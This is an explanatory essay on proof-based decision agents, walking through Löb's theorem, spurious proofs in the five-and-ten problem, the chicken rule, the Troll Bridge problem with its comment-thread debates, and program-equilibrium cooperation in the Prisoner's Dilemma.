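# Troll Bridge and the Prisoner's Dilemma as tests of how proof-based agents treat logical links

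## How an agent can choose by proving things about itself

Before an agent that has its own source code can compare its options, it must settle when the logical consequences of "I do this" count as consequences of doing it. The question arises because the code determines which option the agent will take, and that fact is logically linked to others.

Decision theory usually assumes that an agent has a function from actions to outcomes, so it can find the utility of each action and pick the action with the highest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how this assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, because such an agent has no function to consult. If the agent is a deterministic program, only one action is consistent with its code, so asking what would happen if it took another means asking about a logical impossibility. Philosophers call the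 answer to such a question a counterpossible, and they have no agreed method for finding one.

In the early 2010s, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the forum LessWrong tried giving an agent a formal theory of arithmetic and letting it search for proofs of what follows from each action. Such an agent responds to any logical link between its action and another fact if the theory can prove the link. In the Troll Bridge problem, this leads the agent to conclude with certainty that a probably safe bridge would blow up if it crossed. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code, it lets the players cooperate. Both results depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

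### The arithmetic behind the agent

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. It consists of some rules for addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Its sentences are about numbers, but programs and proofs are finite pieces of text, and a fixed code can turn text into numbers. PA can therefore also express claims about what a program outputs and what PA itself proves. The notation □X stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of X", or "PA proves X" for short. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ is the claim that PA is inconsistent.

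Some sentences assert only that a mechanical search eventually succeeds. Logicians call them Σ1 sentences. "This program halts with output 7" is one. So is □X, since a program could list all PA proofs in order and stop at the first proof of X. PA proves every true sentence of this kind, a property called Σ1-completeness. The reason is simple: if a program halts with output 7, its run is a finite list of steps, PA can check each of them, and the checked list is a proof. PA can also carry out this argument about itself. For every Σ1 sentence S, PA proves S → □S, and taking □X for S gives □X → □□X. (Nothing similar holds for programs that run forever. PA may fail to prove that they do.)

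We need two more facts about □. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X, again by Σ1-completeness. PA also proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because joining a proof of X → Y with a proof of X gives a proof of Y.

People who work with PA believe that it is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove □X → X ("if PA proves X, then X") for every sentence X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the best-known case, which is that a consistent PA does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general. If PA proves □X → X for some sentence X, then it also proves X.

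The proof is short. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence L for which PA proves

L ↔ (□L → X).

L amounts to "if PA proves this very sentence, then X". Now assume that PA proves □X → X, and reason in PA:

1. Suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → X, it follows that □(□L → X).
2. From □L it also follows that □□L, by Σ1-completeness.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give □X. So □L → □X.
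4. By the assumption, □X → X. So □L → X.
5. But □L → X is just L. So PA has now proved L.
6. Since PA proves L, it proves □L.
7. Lines 4 and 6 give X.

The argument uses only the implication from □X to X, so it doesn't depend on what X is about. Gödel's theorem is the special case where X is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, a PA that proved its own consistency would prove a contradiction. PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□X → X) → □X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives this formula as the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability. The fact about □□ used in line 2 can be derived from it.

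In ordinary mathematics, we rarely have a proof of □X → X without already having a proof of X. But if a program responds to finding a proof of X by doing something that makes X true, we can prove □X → X from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, X is then provable.

### A program that searches for proofs

Let U be a program that computes the agent's utility and A the agent's own program, which runs somewhere inside U. A has the source code of both. (A standard trick, quining, lets a program contain a full description of itself.) A proof-based agent then looks like this:

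```
def A():
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the largest u found
```

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) made the idea exact by letting A consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves any given sentence. "UDT" is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In UDT, an agent considers what follows from its algorithm's output, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. No computer has such an oracle, but the model is meant to define "best action", and the oracle removes an arbitrary limit on proof length that an earlier version needed in its code.

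Slepnev's test case was Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and always puts $1,000 in another. In the program U, the predictor is an extra call to A. PA proves from the source of U alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box without being told that the predictor runs a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as a main attraction of the approach, because proofs about U account for every copy of the agent without a separate procedure for finding them.

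The weakness lies in the arrow, because in logic "A() = a → U() = u" is true whenever A() = a is false, whatever u is. So a sentence meant to describe the result of an action can be true just because the agent does not take that action.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose someone offers the agent a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all it cares about. U returns 5 if A takes the five and 10 if A takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent which, with an oracle in place of their long proof search, comes to this:

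```
def A():
    if PA proves "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
       for some x > y among 0, 5 and 10:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent takes the five, even though U gives 5 for the five and 10 for the ten. From reading U, one would expect the agent to find no proof with x > y and so take the ten by default.

Let X be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". Suppose □X. Then the oracle reports a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and A returns 5. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because A does not return 10 and an implication with a false antecedent holds. Therefore X is true. PA can carry out this argument from the source code of A and U, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, so the agent finds the proof and returns 5.

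X is true, so PA has made no mistake in proving it. The agent refuses the ten because of a proof that taking it would bring nothing, and that proof, called a spurious proof, exists only because the agent refuses the ten. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent's error is stable. Further thought does not remove it, and since the agent never takes the ten, it never gets the experience that would correct it.

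They also answer the objection that a real agent is never quite certain of its situation. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can run the same argument within the 95%. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the problem either. An agent with a time limit may not find a proof that exists, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. Demski and Garrabrant's original agent has a time limit, and it still takes the five if the limit is long enough.

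The example has a built-in bias, as they admit, because a proof triggers the five and the ten is only the default. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out what happens without this bias. For each action, his agent goes down a fixed list of possible utilities, using an oracle, and stores the first one that PA can prove for that action. It then takes the action with the largest stored value. Suppose the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, it would also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 0", so the agent would store 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. PA therefore proves that □(A() ≠ 10) implies A() ≠ 10, so by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the five. If the ten's list begins with 10 instead, this problem does not arise, because the agent checks the correct value first. Benson-Tilsen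 showed that such an agent's choice depends only on the real payoffs and the first entry of each list.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that accepts proofs from an outside source after checking that they are valid. One action pays 5 and any other pays 10. The source searches for a proof that the first action pays 5 and that anything else pays at most 5. If it finds one, the agent acts on it, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists. The agent confirms that the proof is valid and takes the 5. Checking validity does not prevent a bad choice of which valid proof to act on.

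### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed the remedy that Slepnev's 2011 model uses. Before the agent looks for utilities, it checks whether PA has ruled out any of its actions, and if so it takes that action at once:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 10": return 10
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 5":  return 5
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
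    return the action with the largest u found
```

The rule is called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. In the version for agents that work with probabilities, if the agent assigns an action probability zero, it takes that action.

Suppose PA proved the spurious sentence "A() = 10 → U() = 0". From the definition of U, PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and the two together imply A() ≠ 10. The first line of the program would then make the agent take the ten, so the spurious sentence would be false. Under the old code, a proof of the sentence made it true, which is why Löb's theorem applied. If PA is sound, it proves no falsehoods, so no proof of the spurious sentence exists under the new code. The first two lines therefore never trigger, the only utilities the agent finds are 5 and 10, and it takes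 the ten.

This argument relies on the soundness of PA, which we can assume from outside PA but which is not available within it. The discussion under Slepnev's post notes that the formal system does not prove the crucial lemma. From the first line of the program, PA proves that □(A() ≠ 10) implies A() = 10. Suppose □(A() ≠ 10). By Σ1-completeness, PA proves that this proof exists, so it also proves A() = 10. PA then proves both A() = 10 and its negation, which gives □⊥. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A() ≠ 10. So PA proves that the condition in the first line holds exactly when PA is inconsistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that this never happens. We can treat the line as dead code because we assume PA is sound, but the agent cannot rule out that the line runs, and Troll Bridge attaches a penalty to exactly that possibility.

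An algorithm given by Soares and Fallenstein provides the same protection without a separate clause. It starts from the best conceivable outcome and works down, returning the first action for which PA proves that outcome. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take that action or another with an equally good proof. A spurious proof therefore makes an action look good rather than bad, and the agent tests the proof by taking the action. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for his class of agents, beginning every list with the highest possible value is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are.

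He was not happy with it, because an agent that plays chicken deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and he found it unclear whether such an agent would keep the clause if it could edit its code. Chicken also works only when the agent evaluates its own choice, because then it can act against the proof. It gives no general account of what would happen if some program did something it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this by applying their best-first algorithm to a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not output Med, so PA also proves that outputting Med implies a payoff of 3. If the algorithm happens to consider Med before High, it names Med as the program's best option.

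### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers argued over which connections a decision should take into account long before anyone wrote proof-searching agents, and the two main positions also apply to these agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states both in a form that suits programs.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an action a by its conditional expectation, the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it takes a. To find this score, the agent adds "I do a" to its beliefs, updates the rest, and calculates the expected utility.

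Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an action *a* by its counterfactual expectation, which is the utility the agent should expect if it took *a*. Judea Pearl's method for computing this is to draw a graph of causes and effects, cut the arrows that lead into the agent's action, set the action to *a*, and recompute the probabilities of the action's effects, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

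A proof-based agent resembles an evidential one. Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, explains that both add the action to what they know and see what the world looks like under that assumption, so both treat their own action as if it were an observation. The agent that tries to prove U() = u from A() = a does this most literally. Both also have trouble evaluating an action they are certain not to take. EDT has to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero, while a proof-based agent can prove that any outcome follows from the action. The chicken rule is a patch for both problems. The two agents handle risk differently, because EDT can weigh a 1% chance of disaster, while the proof-based agent of the pseudocode responds only to what PA proves.

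An agent that treats its action as an observation can infer what must have caused that action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes an inferior action and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and ought to pay for a reset. The best action therefore scores badly because of what it implies about the agent, rather than because of its consequences.

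Another example shows how much the error can cost. An agent has invested in a company and gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying proves that there is no scandal, and refusing proves that there is one. EDT compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent known to pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so it loses about $100.2 million on average, while an agent known to refuse loses $0.6 million.

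CDT refuses to pay, since the scandal is not downstream of the payment. That counts in its favour until one turns to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, once, with no communication. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 1−1 = 0 | 1, 1 |

The lower-left entry is 3, 0, which means a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1.

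Suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program, and both know it. Neither copy causes the other's move, so a CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other copy cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2p and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the CDT agent defects whatever p is. Many decision theorists endorse defecting even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein disagree because, they argue, CDT compares outcomes that cannot occur, since one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. A proof-based agent never considers those outcomes. PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

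### What to do with a logical link

In both the blackmail case and the game between copies, the agent's action gives it evidence about a fact that it does not cause. Ignoring this evidence saves the agent $100 million in the blackmail case but loses it a point of utility in the game between copies. An agent can treat such a link between its action and a fact in three ways, and the Prisoner's Dilemma distinguishes them.

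An agent can follow the link by treating the other player's move as varying with its own, as EDT and proof search both do. The link need not be perfect. Against an opponent that makes the same move with probability q and the opposite move otherwise, cooperating has a conditional expected payoff of 2q and defecting has one of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so an agent that follows the link cooperates when q is above three quarters. At q = 0.9, the expected payoffs are 1.8 and 1.2. When the two programs differ but can read each other's code, the link is harder to establish. Löb's theorem establishes it for FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

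The agent can cut the link by holding the linked fact fixed, as CDT does with p. This changes only the calculation; the agent's code still ties its move to its copy's. It is hard to say which facts to hold fixed. A causal graph settles this for causal connections, but Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory way to draw a graph that also contains the logical ones. Drawing one would require recognising, for example, that an opponent written in another programming language runs the same algorithm.

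An agent can also cut the link between its action and the other copy's by randomising. Suppose each copy occasionally lets a private coin decide. On those occasions the agent's move carries no information about the other copy, which cooperates with the same probability p however the coin falls. An agent that judges its options by those occasions expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it goes back to defecting. A commenter on Slepnev's post raised this objection to an early proposal to remove spurious proofs by adding a little randomness. The commenter argued that the copies would need correlated coins for the method to work as intended, which is not very realistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike holding a fact fixed, randomising also changes what the agent does. The coin is part of its program, so an opponent that reads the program can take the coin into account.

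## The Troll Bridge problem and its proof

An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself gains by acting on the logical link between its move and the copy's, but an agent that acts on a logical link in Troll Bridge gives up a prize it could have had.

The agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, which always works, or take a bridge, which is better as long as the bridge holds. A troll under the bridge has read the agent's source code. It blows up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic.

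The results are Sam Eisenstat's. In 2015 he published the core of the mathematics, with different payoffs and no troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Demski thought that version was hard to understand because it has no story, so he wrote *Troll Bridge* to introduce the problem, which had been circulating for some time. He thinks, but isn't sure, that the troll story came from "Tsvi", presumably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

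### Payoffs and programs

A safe crossing pays 10, an explosion pays −10, and staying off the bridge pays 0. The troll needs an exact test for a bad reason, and the test is whether PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() = cross and PA proves a contradiction: return -10
    if A() = cross:                               return 10
    return 0
```

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "crossing yields 10". An agent that trusted such a theory would cross whether or not crossing was a good idea, and the troll punishes that kind of crossing. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone who works with it believes, the troll never acts, and a program with the single line "return cross" would get the 10.

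The agent in the story is more careful. It looks for a proof of the best payoff first and works down:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":  return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":  return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":   return stay
    return stay
```

This is Soares and Fallenstein's best-first search, which includes the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, the first line would make it cross. The agent is therefore safe from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

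### The proof, line by line

Write C for "A() = cross" and B for the bad news, "C → U() = −10". The aim is to show that PA proves B. Reason in PA:

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also C.
3. The agent crosses only on the first or the third line of its program, so □(C → U() = 10) or □(C → U() = 0).
4. Each of these conflicts with □B about what crossing pays. PA can combine the two conflicting implications, so □¬C.
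5. Since PA refutes C, it proves anything that begins "C →". In particular, □(C → U() = 10).
6. By Σ1-completeness, □□(C → U() = 10).
7. PA proves, from the first line of the agent's program, that □(C → U() = 10) implies C. With line 6, this gives □C.
8. Lines 4 and 7 together give □⊥.
9. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
10. Lines 2 to 9 derived U() = −10 from C, so they establish C → U() = −10, which is B. They did so on the supposition □B. So □B → B.

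By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

*Troll Bridge* covers lines 5 to 8 only briefly. Demski infers the inconsistency of PA directly from the conflicting proofs, arguing that 10 would have to equal −10. But "crossing yields 10" and "crossing yields −10" are both true of an agent that doesn't cross, so a theory can prove both without contradicting itself. Together they imply only that the agent doesn't cross. To reach a contradiction, PA must also prove that the agent does cross, which it can do only because this agent crosses whenever PA proves that it won't. A reader asked about this step in the comments and then supplied the missing derivation, which is the one given above.

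The order of the suppositions also matters. Demski's original layout applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter called Stuart objected that one cannot in general conclude "A implies X" from "A implies (□X → X)". If A is the sentence □X → X itself, the premise is trivial, and the conclusion would be (□X → X) → X for every X. With ⊥ for X, this amounts to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. Stuart also noted that the step is valid if "provable" means provable from PA with A as an extra axiom. The proof above does this by making crossing part of the sentence B to which it applies the theorem.

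Once PA proves B, the agent would cross only if PA also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0. Lines 4 to 8 show that PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent stays and gets 0.

PA does not prove that the agent stays, however. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove the sentence in the first line of the program, and the agent would cross, so □⊥ implies C. B gives the converse, because crossing yields −10 only when PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that C and □⊥ are equivalent, and since it cannot refute □⊥, by Gödel's second theorem, it cannot refute C. In the five-and-ten problem, the damaging sentence about the ten was provable because PA proved that the agent would not take the ten. Here the chicken rule prevents PA from proving that the agent stays, but PA still proves that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent.

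### Why staying makes sense and the certainty does not

Demski does not object to the agent staying put. To cross, the agent would need a proof that crossing yields 10, which would also prove that PA is consistent if the agent crosses. An agent that acts only on proof and cannot weigh risks has no grounds for crossing a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic.

The agent's reason for staying looks wrong. Someone who trusts PA would expect the bridge to hold, and someone more cautious would be unsure, but the agent is sure, on the basis of a valid proof, that the bridge would blow up. Stuart asked whether that proof reveals anything about the agent's counterfactual reasoning, since Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists without showing what it looks like. Demski answered that for this agent the provable consequences of an action serve as its counterfactuals. The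 agent compares its options by what PA proves about them, and PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent would have stayed off the bridge even with a better argument, so its faulty reasoning does not lower its payoff. Only an agent that can take a calculated risk could do worse because of such reasoning.

### An agent that can take risks

*Troll Bridge* therefore gives a second version, for an agent with a probability distribution P. The distribution respects logic: P gives probability zero to anything that PA refutes. The agent maximises expected utility, computed as EDT computes it, by conditioning on the action. It has a chicken rule for each action and stays if there is a tie:

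```
def A():
    if P(cross) = 0:           return cross
    if P(stay) = 0:            return stay
    if EU(cross) > EU(stay):   return cross
    return stay
```

The troll now watches the program directly. It blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses on the first line, and the payoffs are as before. With C and B as above, reason in PA:

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also C.
3. PA refutes "C and U() ≠ −10", so P gives that combination probability zero. If P(C) is above zero, then EU(cross) = −10.
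4. PA proves that staying pays 0, so in that case EU(stay) = 0.
5. Since −10 is less than 0, the agent cannot have crossed on the third line. It crossed on the first, with P(C) = 0.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, so U() = −10.
7. So □B → B.

Löb's theorem again gives B. The detour through the inconsistency of PA drops out, because the troll checks the chicken rule itself.

"Respecting logic" usually means assigning probability zero to whatever PA refutes and probability one to whatever PA proves. The proof uses only the first rule. The two rules are equivalent if PA is consistent, but they conflict if it is inconsistent, since PA then both proves and refutes every sentence. A proof in PA about the agent has to allow for the inconsistent case. The argument still holds there, because the zero rule gives every sentence probability zero, so the agent crosses on the first line and the bridge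 blows up.

The agent now knows B, so its expected utility for crossing is −10, and it stays. The first line runs only if P(cross) is zero. If P gives zero only to sentences that PA refutes, this line works like the original chicken rule and never runs as long as PA is sound. The bridge is then safe, so the agent forgoes 10 by staying.

The proof barely depends on how bad the explosion is. Demski reduces the loss from 10 to 0.000001. An agent that gave probability p to an explosion would then expect 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p from crossing, and it should cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. But the proof-based agent still refuses to cross, because line 5 of the proof requires only that an explosion be worse than staying.

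Thinking that its logic is almost certainly sound doesn't help the agent either. Suppose it gives probability 0.001 to the first line firing. If that line fires, the agent crosses, and it knows from B that it crosses in no other way, so it gives crossing a probability of 0.001 too. The probability of an explosion given that it crosses is the ratio of the two numbers, which is 1. If it lowers the first probability to one in a billion, the second falls by the same factor and the ratio stays at 1. The agent's confidence in its logic makes it confident that it won't cross, but doesn't change what it expects to happen if it does.

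### Agents that have not found every proof

No real agent has a probability distribution that respects every proof in PA. Demski claims that the argument only requires the agent to respect the proofs it has seen and eventually see this one. Once an uncertain reasoner has seen a proof, it should treat the conclusion as settled, just as an omniscient reasoner would.

A commenter pointed out that the proof has a problem for limited agents under either reading of □. If □ means "PA proves", line 5 fails, because a limited agent may not have found the proof of B and so may still expect a gain and cross. If □ means "the agent's own search finds a proof", line 5 holds, but a limited search proves only finitely many sentences, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Demski accepted that the second reading is the right one and pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem.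 He also conceded that the argument for limited agents then needs further assumptions, because nothing guarantees in general that a bounded search will find the right proof about itself.

Another commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it finds the proof. It could reason that it is generally sensible and that the troll leaves sensible agents alone, so it may as well cross. Demski objected that ordinary EDT has to finish computing its expectations before it acts, so the proposal needs a rule for when to stop. Demski also pointed out that the proof is short, so an agent would have to stop very early to avoid it, when its beliefs about everything else were still poor.

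### Does the result depend on the default action?

Stuart raised a different objection, that the argument seems to depend on an arbitrary detail of the agent's program. He suggested that if the last line were changed to "return cross", crossing would no longer imply that the agent found a proof, so line 3 of the first proof would fail.

This change has no effect on the program printed above. PA proves from the source of U that staying yields utility 0, so the agent always stops by the fourth line and never reaches the last. Stuart then described a general agent that works down a list of utilities and tries every action at each one, and he himself noticed that its default is irrelevant. He thought the proof failed for this agent, but Demski worked through the cases and showed that it holds, and Stuart agreed.

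Demski has two replies for agents that reach their default. First, he finds it worrying if an agent's good sense depends on which action its programmer put in the last line, because the programmer would need a way to choose that line well in advance, and he sees none. Second, the troll can adapt. If it blows up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its last line or PA is inconsistent, the agent again concludes that crossing means an explosion, though Demski said when he proposed this variant in the comments that he had not checked the proof in detail. He changes the troll in a similar way for the probabilistic agent: if ties lead the agent to cross, the troll blows up the bridge when there is a tie. The original troll would have been enough in that case, because once the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, staying is strictly better and no tie can arise.

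### Is the agent's reasoning sane?

The commenter Gurkenglas defended the proof-based agent with a shorter version of its argument. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up.

Suppose that the agent crosses because PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent crosses, that U() = 10, and that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. (If the agent crosses on the third line instead, PA has proved that crossing pays 0. Crossing never pays 0, so PA has proved that the agent doesn't cross, and the contradiction follows as in lines 5 to 8.) This argument never assumes that PA has already proved that crossing is bad.

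Demski found the reasoning neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. He compared it to that of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the combination, so she concludes that the move would lose and does not make it. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about how well she plays before she has worked out where it leads.

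Gurkenglas replied that such inferences can be good. If a player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were weak, she should be wary of moves that look especially attractive to weak players. Demski conceded this but maintained that the inference goes wrong if the player's only reason to think the move bad is that she would play badly after it, and her only reason to expect bad play is that she had made a bad move.

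The dispute then depends on whether the agent has an independent reason to distrust a crossing. The proof-based agent arguably does, because it acts only on proof and no sound proof of safety exists, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski said he could imagine coming to count this agent as sane. The probabilistic agent needs only a good enough gamble to cross, not a proof of safety, so Gurkenglas's argument doesn't apply to it. It reaches its certainty only through Löb's theorem, by reasoning about what would follow if it already had a proof that crossing is bad. The case against these agents therefore rests mainly on the probabilistic version.

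### Does the agent control whether arithmetic is consistent?

Demski also objects that the agent reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by stepping onto the bridge. Several commenters denied that the agent reasons this way. Gurkenglas described an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise, and asked whether it chooses whether it is insane by choosing whether to jump. Another commenter pointed out that the consistency of the logic determines what the agent does, not the reverse. In this commenter's view, an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start across should draw the same conclusion as the agent, but the agent should not use that conclusion while it is still deciding.

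Demski agreed with both points. The agent picks its action by checking what the action implies. Causal decision theorists would describe this as treating implication as if it were control, just as they accuse EDT of treating correlation as causation. Demski never claimed that the agent has opinions about causation.

One commenter defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. If someone who reasons in PA saw a ball stop and also saw it keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense the ball controls PA's consistency. Likewise, the commenter argued, an agent makes PA inconsistent if it does something its source code implies it won't do. Ruling this out requires assuming that PA is consistent, which the agent is not entitled to assume. Demski answered that PA proves "not both A and not-A" for every sentence A, so an agent that reasons in PA may doubt that PA is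 consistent, but it does not expect to see a ball both stop and keep rolling. He admitted that he had no direct argument against the idea of control, but he objected to its results: the agent is, in effect, certain of the explosion only because it is certain of it, and it ends up with less than it could have had.

He also reports that some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent controls what PA proves and call the problem unfair. He thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for an agent to think it has this control. The loss of utility does not settle the question for the proof-based agent, which has no proof of safety to act on anyway. It is a stronger objection to the probabilistic agent, which gives up 10 to avoid a loss of a millionth.

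The complaint about unfairness also depends on what the troll counts as a bad reason. A commenter proposed a general definition, on which an agent crosses for a bad reason if it crosses despite a proof that crossing yields −10. The commenter argued that practically any agent does badly under this definition, including agents whose counterfactuals have nothing to do with proofs. Demski rejected the definition because it assumes that a proof about an action settles how good the action is, which is the point in dispute. He would instead fit the test to the theory being examined, so that the troll punishes only what the theory's own supporters would call a bad reason. Someone who holds that agents should evaluate actions by proof has to admit that an inconsistent proof system is a bad reason to do anything.

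### Learners that the troll punishes for exploring

A troll can also defeat a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions work best. Such a learner must sometimes try actions at random, and the troll can blow up the bridge whenever a random action leads the learner to cross. The learner may then never find out that the bridge is otherwise safe. *Troll Bridge* treats this as a different problem, because the outcome depends on what the learner expects at the start.

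A simple learner might keep a running estimate of each action's reward, usually choose the action with the higher estimate, and choose at random in one round out of ten. If its initial estimates are −1 for crossing and 0 for staying, it crosses only at random and loses 10 each time, so its estimate for crossing falls toward −10. If its initial estimate for crossing is 5, it crosses on purpose and gains 10 each time. Half of its random choices are also crossings, and those cause explosions, but its crossings still average about 8.9 overall. Unless it has a run of explosions at the very start, it never has a reason to stop crossing. By contrast, the agent that reasons its way to B would not cross, however low a probability it initially assigned to an explosion.

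Demski considers a harsher troll that rules out this escape. It punishes every crossing unless the learner already has a record of successful crossings to justify it. No learner can build up that record, so all of them fail, whatever they expected at first. They are still right to stop crossing, just as a learner that gets burned whenever it puts its hand in the fire is right to keep its hand out. The probabilistic agent at the original bridge, by contrast, stays away without having had any bad experience.

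The simple learner also does not need a chicken rule, because it does not consult proofs about its own actions. In Demski's examples, every agent vulnerable to the Löbian argument has a chicken rule or something that works like one, such as exploration in an agent that also reasons about its own program. Dropping the rule would let spurious proofs back in, and they are a much more common danger than the Löbian argument. Demski leaves two possibilities open. Decision theorists might find another way to block spurious proofs, perhaps through a full account of what would follow if an agent did something it does not do. Or Troll Bridge might be too hard a test, and decision theorists might have to accept that agents that reason about themselves fail it.

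## Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma through a short proof

The agent in Troll Bridge misses out on a prize of 10 because of a valid proof about its own action. A proof that also rests on Löb's theorem gains each player an extra point in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as the players are programs that can read each other's code.

Suppose two people each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person could have done better by submitting a different program while the other program stayed the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004. The program that always defects forms an equilibrium with itself, because nothing earns more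 than 1 against it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program DefectBot and the program that always cooperates CooperateBot. They look for programs that get 2 each and that no opponent can exploit.

### Running the opponent, or recognising it

Suppose a program predicts its opponent's move by running the opponent on the program's own source code, and then plays the same move. If it meets a copy of itself, neither program ever finishes, because each simulation starts another. A time limit doesn't help much, because each program runs out of time while the opponent it is simulating is still running a simulation of its own. Both then play whatever default move their programmers chose.

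Caspar Oesterheld avoids the regress with a program that cooperates at once with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the move. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) discuss this approach as the main rival to proof search. Between two copies of the program, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all those above it do too. DefectBot earns 3 against this program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average, so switching to DefectBot doesn't raise a player's average score if ε is below one half. The program does lose to DefectBot in a fraction ε of games. Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a proof search can take even less if it first tries the hypotheses that would close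 such a loop.

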